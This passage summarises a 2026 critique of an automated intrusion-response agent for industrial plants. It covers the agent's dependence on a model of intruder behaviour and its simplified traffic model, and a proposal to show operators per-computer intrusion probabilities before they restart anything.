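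Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points to another weakness. The agent updates its guesses using a model of how the intruder behaves, so its good results depend partly on knowledge of the intruder. The traffic model is also simplified. Estimating how traffic depends on the full state of the system would have taken about 100 million measurements. Le and Stadler collected 40,000 over 14 days, so they modelled only how traffic depends on the intruder's latest action.

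Pogorelec suggests that plants could use the probabilities without the agent, by displaying on a console the probability that an intruder controls each computer. An operator who saw 30% beside a tank could check its level and the valve before deciding on a restart. If a plant wants some automatic response, resetting a spare operator screen is a safer start than resetting the process, because a mistaken reset does little harm as long as another screen still works.
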